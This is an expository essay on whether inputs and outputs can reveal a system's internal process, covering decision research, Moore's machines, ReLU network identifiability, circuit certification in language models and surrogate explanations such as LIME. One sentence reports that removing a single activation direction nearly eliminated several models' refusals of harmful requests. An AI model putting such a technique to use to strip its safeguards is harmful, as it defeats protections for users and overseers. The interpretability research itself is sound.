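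In eye-tracking studies, people can see all the information at once, and modern cameras can follow their gaze without touching them. The records can contradict a model in the same way as Mouselab records, and they also capture glances too quick for a mouse. But researchers have to assume that people process what they look at, and they have to choose the right measure. In a study by Nina Horstmann and colleagues, people told to deliberate looked at more items, and at the same items more often, than people told to decide intuitively. The length of each look didn't differ, so a researcher who measured only that would have missed the effect.

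*Analyzing response times to understand decision processes* (Gaissmaier, Fific and Rieskamp, 2011) discusses the case where two models predict the same choices through different mechanisms. Response times are useful here. A model that stops after one comparison on some problems but needs three on others predicts that people will answer the first kind faster. But a response time is the total for reading, deciding and responding, so very different sequences of steps can produce the same time.

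### The priority heuristic

Psychologists have argued over all of these records in a dispute about how people choose between gambles. In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each gamble and takes the gamble with the higher total. Prospect theory changes the values and the probabilities but keeps the multiplying and adding. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a procedure with neither. For two gambles that each have two possible outcomes, neither of them a loss, it works like this:

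1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where the minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The tenth in the first step is rounded to a number such as 10, 20, 50 or 100.

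In a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, the minimum gains are 0 and 3,000, which differ by far more than the threshold of 500 (400, rounded). The heuristic stops there and picks the certain gain, as 80% of people did. In a choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, both minimums are 0, and their probabilities, 80% and 75%, are too close for the heuristic to choose between them. It therefore picks the gamble with the larger prize, as 65% of people did. Expected utility theory can't explain both majority choices. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the first choice implies that 3,000 is worth more than four-fifths as much as 4,000, and the second implies that it is worth less than that. Prospect theory can explain both by adjusting the weight of each probability.

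Brandstätter and his co-authors then tested how often the heuristic predicted the majority's choice in problems that other researchers had devised. They compared it with several models, including cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory with five adjustable parameters.

| Problems | Priority heuristic | Cumulative prospect theory, parameters from other problems (average) | Cumulative prospect theory, parameters fitted to the same problems |
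|---|---|---|---|
| 14 simple gambles | 100% | 64% | not available |
| 90 pairs of five-outcome gambles | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| 56 choices inferred from how people valued gambles | 89% | 79% | 91% |

The heuristic has no parameters to adjust, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. But the results behind the averages vary a lot. For the five-outcome gambles, cumulative prospect theory predicted 67% correctly with one set of borrowed parameters and 87% with another.

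These results concern majorities, whose members may choose the same gamble for different reasons. When Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur looked at individuals' choices, cumulative prospect theory predicted them better than the heuristic did. Brandstätter and his co-authors even relied partly on choices to order the heuristic's steps. To decide whether probability should come before the maximum gain, they gave 41 students four problems in which probability favoured one gamble and the maximum gain favoured the other. On average, 81% chose the gamble that probability favoured. This shows which consideration tended to prevail, but not which one the students looked at first.

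### Where people looked

*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck, and Willemsen, 2008) tested the heuristic as a description of the process by translating its steps into predictions about which boxes people would open. For example, people should look at minimum gains more often and for longer than at maximum gains. The heuristic accounted for some of the variation in attention to outcomes, but not for the frequent moves between an outcome and its probability. Someone who multiplies the two needs to make such moves, whereas someone who follows the heuristic should mostly compare the two gambles' minimums, then their probabilities.

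Of the 28 tests in the paper, 11 came out as the heuristic predicted, 3 came out the opposite way and 14 were not significant, according to a later count in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013). Johnson and his co-authors thought one of the three reversals, the test of moves between outcomes and probabilities, mattered more than the rest. In *Postscript*, their final reply in the exchange, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig agreed that it was important but disputed what it showed.

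Their main argument was that people have to read the gambles before they can compare them. Two gambles with two outcomes each contain eight pieces of information, so reading everything once takes seven moves. If people read one gamble and then the other, four of those moves are between an outcome and its probability, whatever strategy they use afterwards. Adding the moves that each strategy then requires gives these predictions:

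| Type of move | Heuristic stops after 1 comparison | After 2 | After 3 | Multiplying and adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between an outcome and its probability | 4 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (42%) | 8 (57%) |
| Between the gambles, for the same kind of information | 2 (25%) | 3 (30%) | 4 (33%) | 2 (14%) |
| Other moves within a gamble | 2 (25%) | 2 (20%) | 3 (25%) | 4 (29%) |

So even people who followed the heuristic exactly would often move between outcomes and probabilities, which is a good reason not to treat the frequency of such moves alone as a refutation. It also makes the heuristic harder to test. When the heuristic stops after one or two comparisons, the two strategies now differ by only 7 percentage points on that measure, and moves between the gambles distinguish them better.

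The reply also criticised a summary measure, the ratio of outcome-probability moves to moves between gambles. Johnson and his co-authors had treated a ratio above 1 as evidence for multiplying and adding. Brandstätter and his co-authors calculated that, without the reading phase, multiplying and adding gives a ratio of 4 and comparing gives 0.5. A group split evenly between the two would average 2.25, so an average of 2 could come from a group in which most people compared. The objection to the cutoff of 1 is sound, but the right cutoff depends on an assumption about how people read, because the table gives the heuristic ratios of between 1.25 and 2 once the reading phase is included.

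Earlier studies had found different results depending on the type of record. Edward Russo and Barbara Dosher found comparisons between options in about half of eye-movement patterns but in more than two-thirds of verbal reports. According to the reply, verbal reports generally show the most comparisons and Mouselab the fewest, with eye tracking in between. Differences between the instruments may therefore explain part of the disagreement about how people choose.

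Pachur and his co-authors, who include all three inventors of the heuristic, then tested it against a generic model that multiplies and adds. They argued that every model departs from the data somewhere, so researchers should ask which departs less. In their first experiment, the heuristic predicted the direction of search better, though not perfectly. Neither model predicted how often people looked at each item. For choices that should end after one comparison, the heuristic implied that 40% of looks would go to minimum outcomes and 20% to maximum outcomes, while the generic model implied 25% each. How often people looked at an item depended mainly on how similar the two gambles were. This is a warning for process tracing generally, because researchers often take frequent looks at an item as a sign that it carries a lot of weight.

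In the second experiment, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic for difficult problems and to make more trade-offs in easy ones. The inventors had already said that the heuristic was meant for difficult choices, and that people have a "toolbox" of several strategies. The toolbox idea is plausible, but it weakens the theory unless the theory specifies when people use each strategy. Otherwise any record that contradicts one heuristic can count as evidence that the person was using another. The 2008 reply acknowledged that those conditions still had to be specified.

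Response times have supported the heuristic less well. People using it should decide faster when it stops earlier, but Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, report that tests failed to support its process predictions even where its predictions about choices succeeded. Together, the records support the idea that people often compare gambles item by item, but not that they generally follow these three steps. Prospect theory has done no better as a description of the process. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard cite work by Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold in which the theory predicted choices well but the process data contradicted the steps it implies.

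### Does the process matter if the predictions are right?

Supporters of prospect theory can answer that the theory was never meant to describe any steps. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case for this position in a 1953 essay, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player calculates the angles with complicated formulas, although no player does. Economists say that the player behaves "as if" making the calculation. Hoffman defended his equations in much the same way, and Hogarth and Karelaia say that the people they study need not be using a linear formula.

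This is a good defense for someone who needs only predictions in familiar conditions, but it's often unclear which models need it. Jarecki and her co-authors asked 62 researchers which of 116 models of cognition were process models. The researchers' agreement was .27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, well below the .60 that counts as good. By Jarecki and her co-authors' own criteria, prospect theory isn't a process model, because it doesn't specify whether people transform the payoffs first, the probabilities first or both at once.

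In a 2010 paper, *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer (one of the inventors of the priority heuristic) objected that behavioral economists promise more realistic psychology than their predecessors, but then add parameters with psychological names to the old formulas and defend the result by how well it fits. For example, 73% of people prefer a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. Prospect theory accounts for this by giving extra weight to very small probabilities. In the priority heuristic, people treat a difference of 0.1 percentage points as negligible and take the bigger prize. Both explanations predict the same choice, but they suggest different remedies for someone who buys too many lottery tickets. If prospect theory is right, it might help to explain how small the chance of winning is. If the priority heuristic is right, it might help more to make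 the difference between two chances look larger, for instance by pointing out that one is double the other.

The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Suppose households base their spending on the income they expect over many years. Most past pay rises were permanent, so an economist's equation shows that households spend 80 cents of every extra dollar. The government then sends each household a single payment. The equation predicts that households will spend 80% of it, but they save most of it because they know it won't be repeated. The equation described their behaviour accurately when extra income usually lasted, and it fails because, under the new policy, an extra dollar now no longer means they can expect more in later years.

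The lender kept its rule when it moved to a new market, but the families change how they respond to income, so even a perfect description of their earlier responses would fail to predict their later ones. Lucas proposed modeling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's goals and how they form expectations. A record of the process doesn't necessarily show what stays the same. If people compare gambles in difficult problems and make trade-offs in easy ones, an accurate description of how they decide in one kind of problem may be wrong for the other.

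### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published by Marcel Binz and colleagues in 2025, introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers built it by further training Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. For participants it had not seen in training, Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and in some kinds of task that were missing from its training.

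Binz and colleagues described Centaur as a model that captures human cognition, and their evidence went beyond choices. People took longer over decisions where Centaur's predictions were more evenly spread among the options. Its internal activations also predicted brain scans better after the extra training than before. Both results are compatible with many processes, because hard choices take longer under most theories, and two systems can represent the same features of a task but use them differently.

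Critics looked for cases in which Centaur would behave differently from a system that worked like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give a particular answer. A participant who understood the new instructions would have obeyed them, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original ones, though less accurately than before. The transcripts also contain each person's earlier choices, and people tend to repeat themselves, so a model can predict many later choices without using the instructions.

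## What inputs and outputs can establish about a process

Centaur's critics looked for inputs on which it would respond differently from a person. Such a mismatch can rule a model out, but how much a match can establish depends on what matched. Two systems might agree on a sample of inputs or on every possible input, and they might also keep agreeing when someone interferes with the steps between input and output.

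Three programs can multiply whole numbers in different ways. One looks up answers in a table of products up to 100 × 100, one adds the first number to itself repeatedly, and one does long multiplication. They all agree on numbers up to 100, so a test on those numbers rules out only programs that get one of the products wrong. Agreement on all whole numbers would rule out the table, but not repeated addition or long multiplication.

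An intervention can distinguish a program that multiplies by repeated addition from one that uses long multiplication. Both give 322 for 23 × 14. Suppose someone changes the stored 23 to 24 right after the program's first step. The repeated-addition program has a running total of 23 and adds 24 thirteen times, giving 335. The long-multiplication program has already calculated 4 × 23 = 92 and adds 10 × 24, giving 332.

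The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn applied this distinction to psychology in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). In his terms, two programs are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. He wanted theories of the mind to be strongly equivalent to the people they describe. An equation like Hoffman's is meant to be at most weakly equivalent.

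Pylyshyn relied partly on response times as evidence of strong equivalence. Repeated addition takes ten times as long for 23 × 140 as for 23 × 14, while long multiplication has only one more digit to process. Inferring the method from these times depends on what the basic operations are, though, because a machine that could do all its additions at once would be about equally fast on both problems.

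*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system's responses to unusual inputs and its patterns of failure can be evidence of which algorithm it uses. This works best when researchers already have a short list of candidate algorithms and know where those algorithms should behave differently.

### Moore's machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore considered an experimenter who can choose a sequential machine's inputs and see its outputs, but can't look inside. Such a machine has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and the next input together determine its next state.

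Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would produce the same outputs, although a different experiment could distinguish the two. This holds even if the experimenter has several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state. Therefore, no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine from among all sequential machines.

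For example, machine A has a button and a lamp, and each press switches the lamp on or off. It needs two states. Machine B does the same for 1,000 presses and then leaves the lamp off forever, which takes 1,001 states. If both start with the lamp off, their lamps match for the first 1,000 presses, and the next press turns on only A's. However many presses an experiment includes, a machine like B with a longer count would match A on all of them.

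Moore also showed that a long enough experiment can identify a machine, except for the names of its states, if the experimenter already knows how many states it has, that it can get from any state to any other, and that no two of its states behave alike. Someone who knew that the lamp's machine had only two states could rule out B before pressing anything.

Some machines can't be told apart by any experiment on the button and the lamp. Machine C counts presses from 0 to 3, then returns to 0, and lights the lamp when the count is odd. It agrees with A on every possible sequence of presses. Even moving C's counter by hand from 1 to 3 makes no difference to the lamp, then or later, so an experimenter would have to read the counter to notice that it has four positions. C could also fairly be described as a two-state machine, since whether its count is odd or even plays the same role as A's state.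 Agreement under interventions therefore may not settle how many states a mechanism should be described as having.

### When a network's outputs reveal its weights

Neural networks can have the same freedom. Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, its bias. In a ReLU network, the neuron passes on the total if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Write ρ(x) for the larger of x and 0. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a small pair of networks that compute the same function:

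ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

Both sides return x when it lies between 0 and 1, 0 when it is lower and 1 when it is higher. But the network on the left has two hidden layers (layers of neurons between the input and the output), and the network on the right has one. For x = 0.3, the neurons on the left produce 0.7 and then 0.3, while those on the right produce 0.3 and 0. An intervention also distinguishes them, because forcing the inner neuron on the left to zero makes that network return 1 for every x, and forcing either neuron on the right to zero does not have this effect on its network.

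Two kinds of change to any ReLU network also leave its function the same. One is reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections. The other is rescaling a neuron, for example by doubling all of its incoming weights and its bias while halving its outgoing weights. The remaining question is whether the function determines everything else about the network.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that a ReLU network's inputs and outputs often reveal its weights and biases. If a network has two inputs, a graph of its output is a surface made of flat pieces that meet along creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the crease is a straight line, and the line's equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to an overall scale, which doesn't matter because the next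 layer's weights can compensate for it. For example, a crease along x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 means that the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 and that the bias is −3 times the first weight. A deeper neuron's crease bends wherever it crosses the crease of an earlier neuron that feeds into it, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between them.

Their algorithm finds the creases by feeding the network chosen inputs and looking for where the slope of the output changes. They prove that it recovers the hidden layers of a fully connected ReLU network (one in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer), up to reordering and rescaling, if neighbouring regions compute different linear functions and the creases of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. The theorem also excludes some exceptional networks that random weights would almost never produce.

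In Rolnick and Körding's tests, the algorithm accurately recovered the first hidden layer of several small networks, trained and untrained, and most of the second layer in networks with two hidden layers. It sometimes missed a few second-layer weights because the two neurons they connected were never active on the same input. Such a weight can change slightly without affecting any output, so even a better algorithm could not always recover it. They also note that a network's owner could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

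Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for networks with a single output whose layers never get wider between the input and the last hidden layer, which must have at least two neurons. For every such architecture, they construct a network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among all networks of that architecture except some degenerate ones. The theorem guarantees that at least one such network exists, but not that a given trained network will be one.

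Many ReLU networks have weights that can't be uniquely determined from their inputs and outputs, even allowing for reordering and rescaling neurons. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, show that every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer has a substantial set of weight settings with symmetries beyond these. Their experiments with random weights suggest that networks are more likely to have these extra symmetries as they get deeper, and less likely as their input and layers widen together. According to Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has some networks whose function fixes their weights. They also constructed networks that have no removable neurons but whose weights can still vary without changing the function,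 so removing redundant neurons doesn't guarantee unique weights.

These theorems are an exception to the rule that outputs don't determine the process, but they depend on knowing what kind of system produced the outputs, much as Moore's experimenter had to know the number of states. The process is identifiable only among networks of the stated kind, meaning that the evidence narrows those networks down to a single candidate. A program that isn't a ReLU network could compute the same function. The theorems also require knowing the function's outputs over a continuous range of inputs, and a high score on a test set is much weaker evidence.

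Even fully reconstructing a network from its inputs and outputs would recover only the weights, which an AI system's developer already has. The weights determine every intermediate number, but they don't explain what those numbers do. Researchers can often find several different simplified circuits that explain the same network equally well.

### The cost of a claim about mechanism

Researchers who have access to a network's internals still have to experiment on it, and they can run only a limited number of trials. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows when a finite experiment can establish a claim about how a system computes, and how many trials the experiment needs.

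The analysis starts with a list of actions available to the experimenter. In each action, the experimenter sets part of the system, lets it run and records something. A mechanism gives the probability of each result of each action. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert a claim, such as "at most three components are enough to carry the answer." If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

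Next, consider every mechanism that would make the claim false. Some of these rivals predict very different results from the true mechanism and are easy to exclude, so the difficulty comes from the rival that is hardest to distinguish. A standard measure of how quickly results count against a rival is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. It is the average, per trial, of the logarithm of how much more probable the true mechanism makes the result than the rival does. The experimenter divides the trials among the actions so as to exclude the hardest rival as quickly as possible. The rate this achieves is the information distance, D*:

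D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ ranges over the rivals, Pₐ gives the probabilities of the results of action a, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on that action. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since rivals may come ever closer to θ without there being a closest one.)

If D* is zero, the experiment can't separate the true mechanism from the rivals. Any certificate then has a probability of at most α of asserting the claim, even though the claim is true, and more trials don't help. If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

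log(1/α) / D*

trials. The logarithm is the natural one. Roughly, the evidence must favour the truth over every rival by odds of 1/α, and each trial adds D* to the logarithm of those odds. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, the minimum is 3.0/0.1, or about 30 trials.

If an intervention succeeded 80% of the time under the true mechanism and 59% under the closest rival, D* would be 0.1. If the closest rival predicted 79%, D* would be only about 0.0003, and the minimum would be nearly 10,000 trials. The formula gives a lower limit, which the best certificates approach as α gets very small. In He and colleagues' experiments, the number of trials needed was often between 4 and 20 times that limit.

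### Two networks with the same outputs

He and colleagues apply this to two very small networks. One is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another. It has four units that are each on or off, and each unit computes, with some random errors, whether an odd number of the other three are on. The other network is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit unreliably copies the one before it. The experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later.

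In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all three other units, and the errors combine so that the output matches the input about 58% of the time. The chain passes the input along a single path, with copying errors just large enough to give the same 58%. D* is therefore zero for any claim that is true only of the recurrent network when the experiment is limited to this input and output.

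The claim He and colleagues tested was about integrated information, a measure of how much causal power over itself a system loses when it is cut into parts. Integrated information theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, which many researchers dispute, but the example doesn't depend on the theory. The value is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

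The match depends on when the experimenter reads the output. After four steps, the recurrent network's output would still agree with the input about 51% of the time, while the chain's output would no longer depend on the input at all. But He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward equivalent for any delay the experimenter chooses, so a longer delay would only change which chain matches the recurrent network.

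Recording only some of a system's internal parts can also leave its process undetermined. In networks with two unrecorded units, recordings of the other units depend only on the product of those two units' reliabilities, each measured from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.64 would produce the same records as 0.4 and 0.8, no matter how long the recording. A single intervention on one of the unrecorded units would distinguish the two cases.

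A model that predicts the results of interventions well can still be wrong about the quantity of interest. He and colleagues fitted models of the correct form to as many as 262,144 results of interventions on small random networks. With the most data, the models' predictions were almost perfect, but about 1% of the models still gave a value for integrated information that was off by more than 20%. This happens because integrated information can jump when the mechanism changes very slightly.

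### Circuits in networks with perfect scores

The size of a circuit can jump in the same way. A circuit is a subset of a network's components claimed to carry out a particular task. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find the circuits, they had a network read two different strings, then replaced some hidden units' activations on one string with those from the other. If the network then continued as though it had read the other string, those units carried the information. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four. They could test every set of units on every case, so sampling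 error doesn't explain the differences.

Some of the differences in circuit size come from the 90% cutoff. If the best pair of units works 89.9% of the time in one network and 90.1% in another, the networks have different circuit sizes even though they may work in almost the same way. One network's circuit size dropped from four to three during training when its best set of three units passed 90%. The circuit sizes do establish that perfect accuracy doesn't determine how information is spread across units, but two networks with different circuit sizes could still follow the same algorithm.

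The researchers then audited seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, small by current standards. The components were attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. The tasks included recalling a country's capital and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Before each audit, the researchers recorded claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions it would take to certify each one.

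The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted, which was meant to contain 80%. One example is enough to show that a small set of heads suffices, but showing that no smaller set would suffice requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

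They also tested whether a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations. In the five models that refused most such requests, removing one direction cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Certifying this took no more than 200 trials per model.

Certificates seem worth the extra trouble. The usual practice is to measure a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and report the result. When He and colleagues did this on models related to GPT-2, an early language model, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. But a certificate covers only the stated claim, for the prompts and kind of intervention tested. It can establish that three heads are enough to carry an answer, but not what they compute or whether another three would also be enough.

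### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have worked out the algorithm that some networks use. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues did this in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) for small networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. There are only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so someone can check a network on all of them.

The networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. With 12 hours instead of 59 numbers, 9 + 5 gives 2. One algorithm, the Clock, adds the two angles, so that the hand turns to 9 and then five hours further. The other, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the positions of the two numbers. If a and b are now the angles of the two numbers, this midpoint is

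cos((a − b)/2) · (cos((a + b)/2), sin((a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets points toward the average of the two angles. For 9 and 5 the average is 7 o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on a clock. For 1 and 1 the average is 1 o'clock, and doubling 1 also gives 2, so opposite slices of the circle stand for the same answer.

The algorithms differ in the factor in front. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Pizza networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others. If someone removed all but one circle, a Pizza network should fail on nearly opposite pairs, while a Clock network should handle them about as well as other pairs.

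The two algorithms also respond differently to small changes in the numbers' positions. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two positions, so moving either number's point by the same small amount changes the result equally. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Zhong and colleagues classified the networks they trained by this difference and by the dependence on the distance between the numbers. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel.

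The evidence also depends on which outputs an observer can see. Two networks can give the same answer to every sum but assign those answers different scores. A Pizza network's score for the right answer tends to be lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite, so someone who could see the scores would have evidence about the algorithm without examining the network's internals.

### Two networks that draw a skull

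*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws an image. One example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from random variations. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network in the ordinary way to draw the same skull.

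The two images look almost identical, but gradually changing a single weight affects the networks very differently. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the face stays intact. In the trained network, changing a weight tends to distort several parts of the image at once, in ways that don't correspond to any feature of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation unified and factored, and the trained network's fractured and entangled.

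This is good evidence that matching an image at every point doesn't determine how a network is organised, but weaker evidence about why the organisation differs. The visitors to Picbreeder reached the skull through a long series of other images, whereas the trained network was given the finished skull as its target from the start, and the comparison covers only a few images. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models are also fractured, and that this makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things, but experiments on networks that draw a single picture can't establish that. The networks are interchangeable for someone who only wants the skull, but only the evolved one has a weight that closes its mouth.

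## Surrogate models that explain an AI system from outside

People whose loans or bail hearings depend on an AI system usually can't examine its weights, but an analyst may be able to give it inputs and record its outputs. With enough records, the analyst can build a surrogate model, a simpler or more accessible stand-in used to explain the system. The usual method is close to the one Hoffman used for clinicians.

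### How to build and read a surrogate

1. Choose a set of inputs and give them to the system.
2. Record the system's outputs.
3. Fit a readable model to those outputs, such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction).
4. Measure the surrogate's fidelity.
5. Read the surrogate as an account of why the system decides as it does.

*ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool for questioning such explanations and includes an example in a few lines of code. The analyst trains a neural network to classify cases, then fits a decision tree to the network's predictions instead of the true classes. The tree has at most three levels, so it classifies every case with three tests or fewer. It is a global surrogate because it stands in for the network on all cases.

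The last step is to infer that a surrogate whose outputs match the system's also explains how the system works. According to *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a surrogate that is similar enough to the system "can be interpreted in its place." But even perfect similarity would not show that the two work in the same way. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, for instance by majority vote. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that for every random forest, there is a single tree that gives the same output on every possible input. This tree correctly predicts what the forest would do if any input changed, but it reaches its output without combining the predictions of many trees. It may also be far too large for anyone to read.

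Readable surrogates usually only approximate the system, and errors can enter at every step of building them. If an analyst creates inputs by varying each feature at random, some will describe impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the surrogate may match the system on these at the expense of accuracy on real applicants. If the analyst records only approvals and rejections, the surrogate can't distinguish applicants who were narrowly rejected from those who were far from approval.

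Fitting a surrogate can give unstable results, a problem the philosopher Andrés Páez discusses in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. A small change in the data can change a test near the top of a decision tree, and everything below it then changes too. Two analysts who sampled the same system could therefore report different main reasons for its decisions. Fidelity wouldn't necessarily show which was right, because many different surrogates can be about equally accurate. Someone who wants to make a system look good can choose a flattering one.

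Fidelity is also an average. If a system has a special rule for 2% of applicants, a surrogate that leaves out the rule can still agree with the system 98% of the time.

Readers of a finished surrogate have nothing to check it against. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, checking an explanation would require knowing the system's internal reasoning. If a surrogate indicates that a system relies on something absurd, readers can't tell whether the system or the surrogate is at fault. The review also cites evidence that people trust predictions more when they come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

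### LIME

A local surrogate has to match the system only near one case. The best-known method for building one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME creates many variations on the case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and gets the system's output for each. It then fits a simple model that gives the most importance to the closest variations. Formally, it looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

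L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the system and x is the case to explain. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features the surrogate uses. L is the surrogate's error in the neighbourhood of x, usually

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is one of the variations and πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from x. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a general version of this formula, in which a multiplier on the penalty sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up for simplicity. The system enters the formula only through its outputs, so nothing in it favours a surrogate that works the way the system does.

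The explanation also depends on how large a neighbourhood the analyst chooses. Suppose a system has two inputs, A and B. Its output is B, plus 50 if A is at least 50. In the case to explain, A is 40. If πₓ follows a normal curve around the case and the variations cover a wide range evenly, the best linear surrogate is as follows:

| Standard deviation of the neighbourhood | Weight on A | Weight on B | Fidelity (R²) |
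|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.00 | .57 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | .90 |

In the narrowest neighbourhood, the surrogate has almost perfect fidelity and gives A no weight, although adding 10 to A would raise the output by 50. Only the surrogate with the worst fidelity ranks A above B. All three correctly summarise how the output varies in their neighbourhoods, but none contains the cutoff.

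Páez notes that LIME can also give different explanations when run twice on the same case, because it generates its variations at random. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the local fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply as the neural networks they explained grew more complex, and that small decision trees did only slightly better.

Researchers can measure local fidelity more thoroughly than the fitting procedure does. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compares system and surrogate on 50,000 artificial cases within a set distance of the original. This test would reveal a poor fit, but not the problem with the narrow neighbourhood in the table, where the fit is excellent. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how the analyst defined the neighbourhood, the share of cases with an acceptable local fit, and where local and global surrogates disagree.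 In the example, comparing the three neighbourhoods would at least show a reader that A matters in a way that a single weight can't express.

### Discrimination low in the tree

A regulator might use a global surrogate to find out whether a system discriminates. Before the research reported in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) assumed that a surrogate tree for a system that discriminated against a group would test for membership of that group on one of its first levels. They found that the test can appear much further down, and that discrimination is even easier to hide when it affects only some members of the group. The result extends to other kinds of surrogate.

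Tree-fitting programs generally start with the test that best separates the decisions overall. A rule that decides the outcome for a small group may separate few decisions in total, so it can end up below the levels a reader sees, or be left out when the analyst limits the tree's depth. A surrogate tree with no test for race or sex near the top is therefore weak evidence that a system treats people equally.

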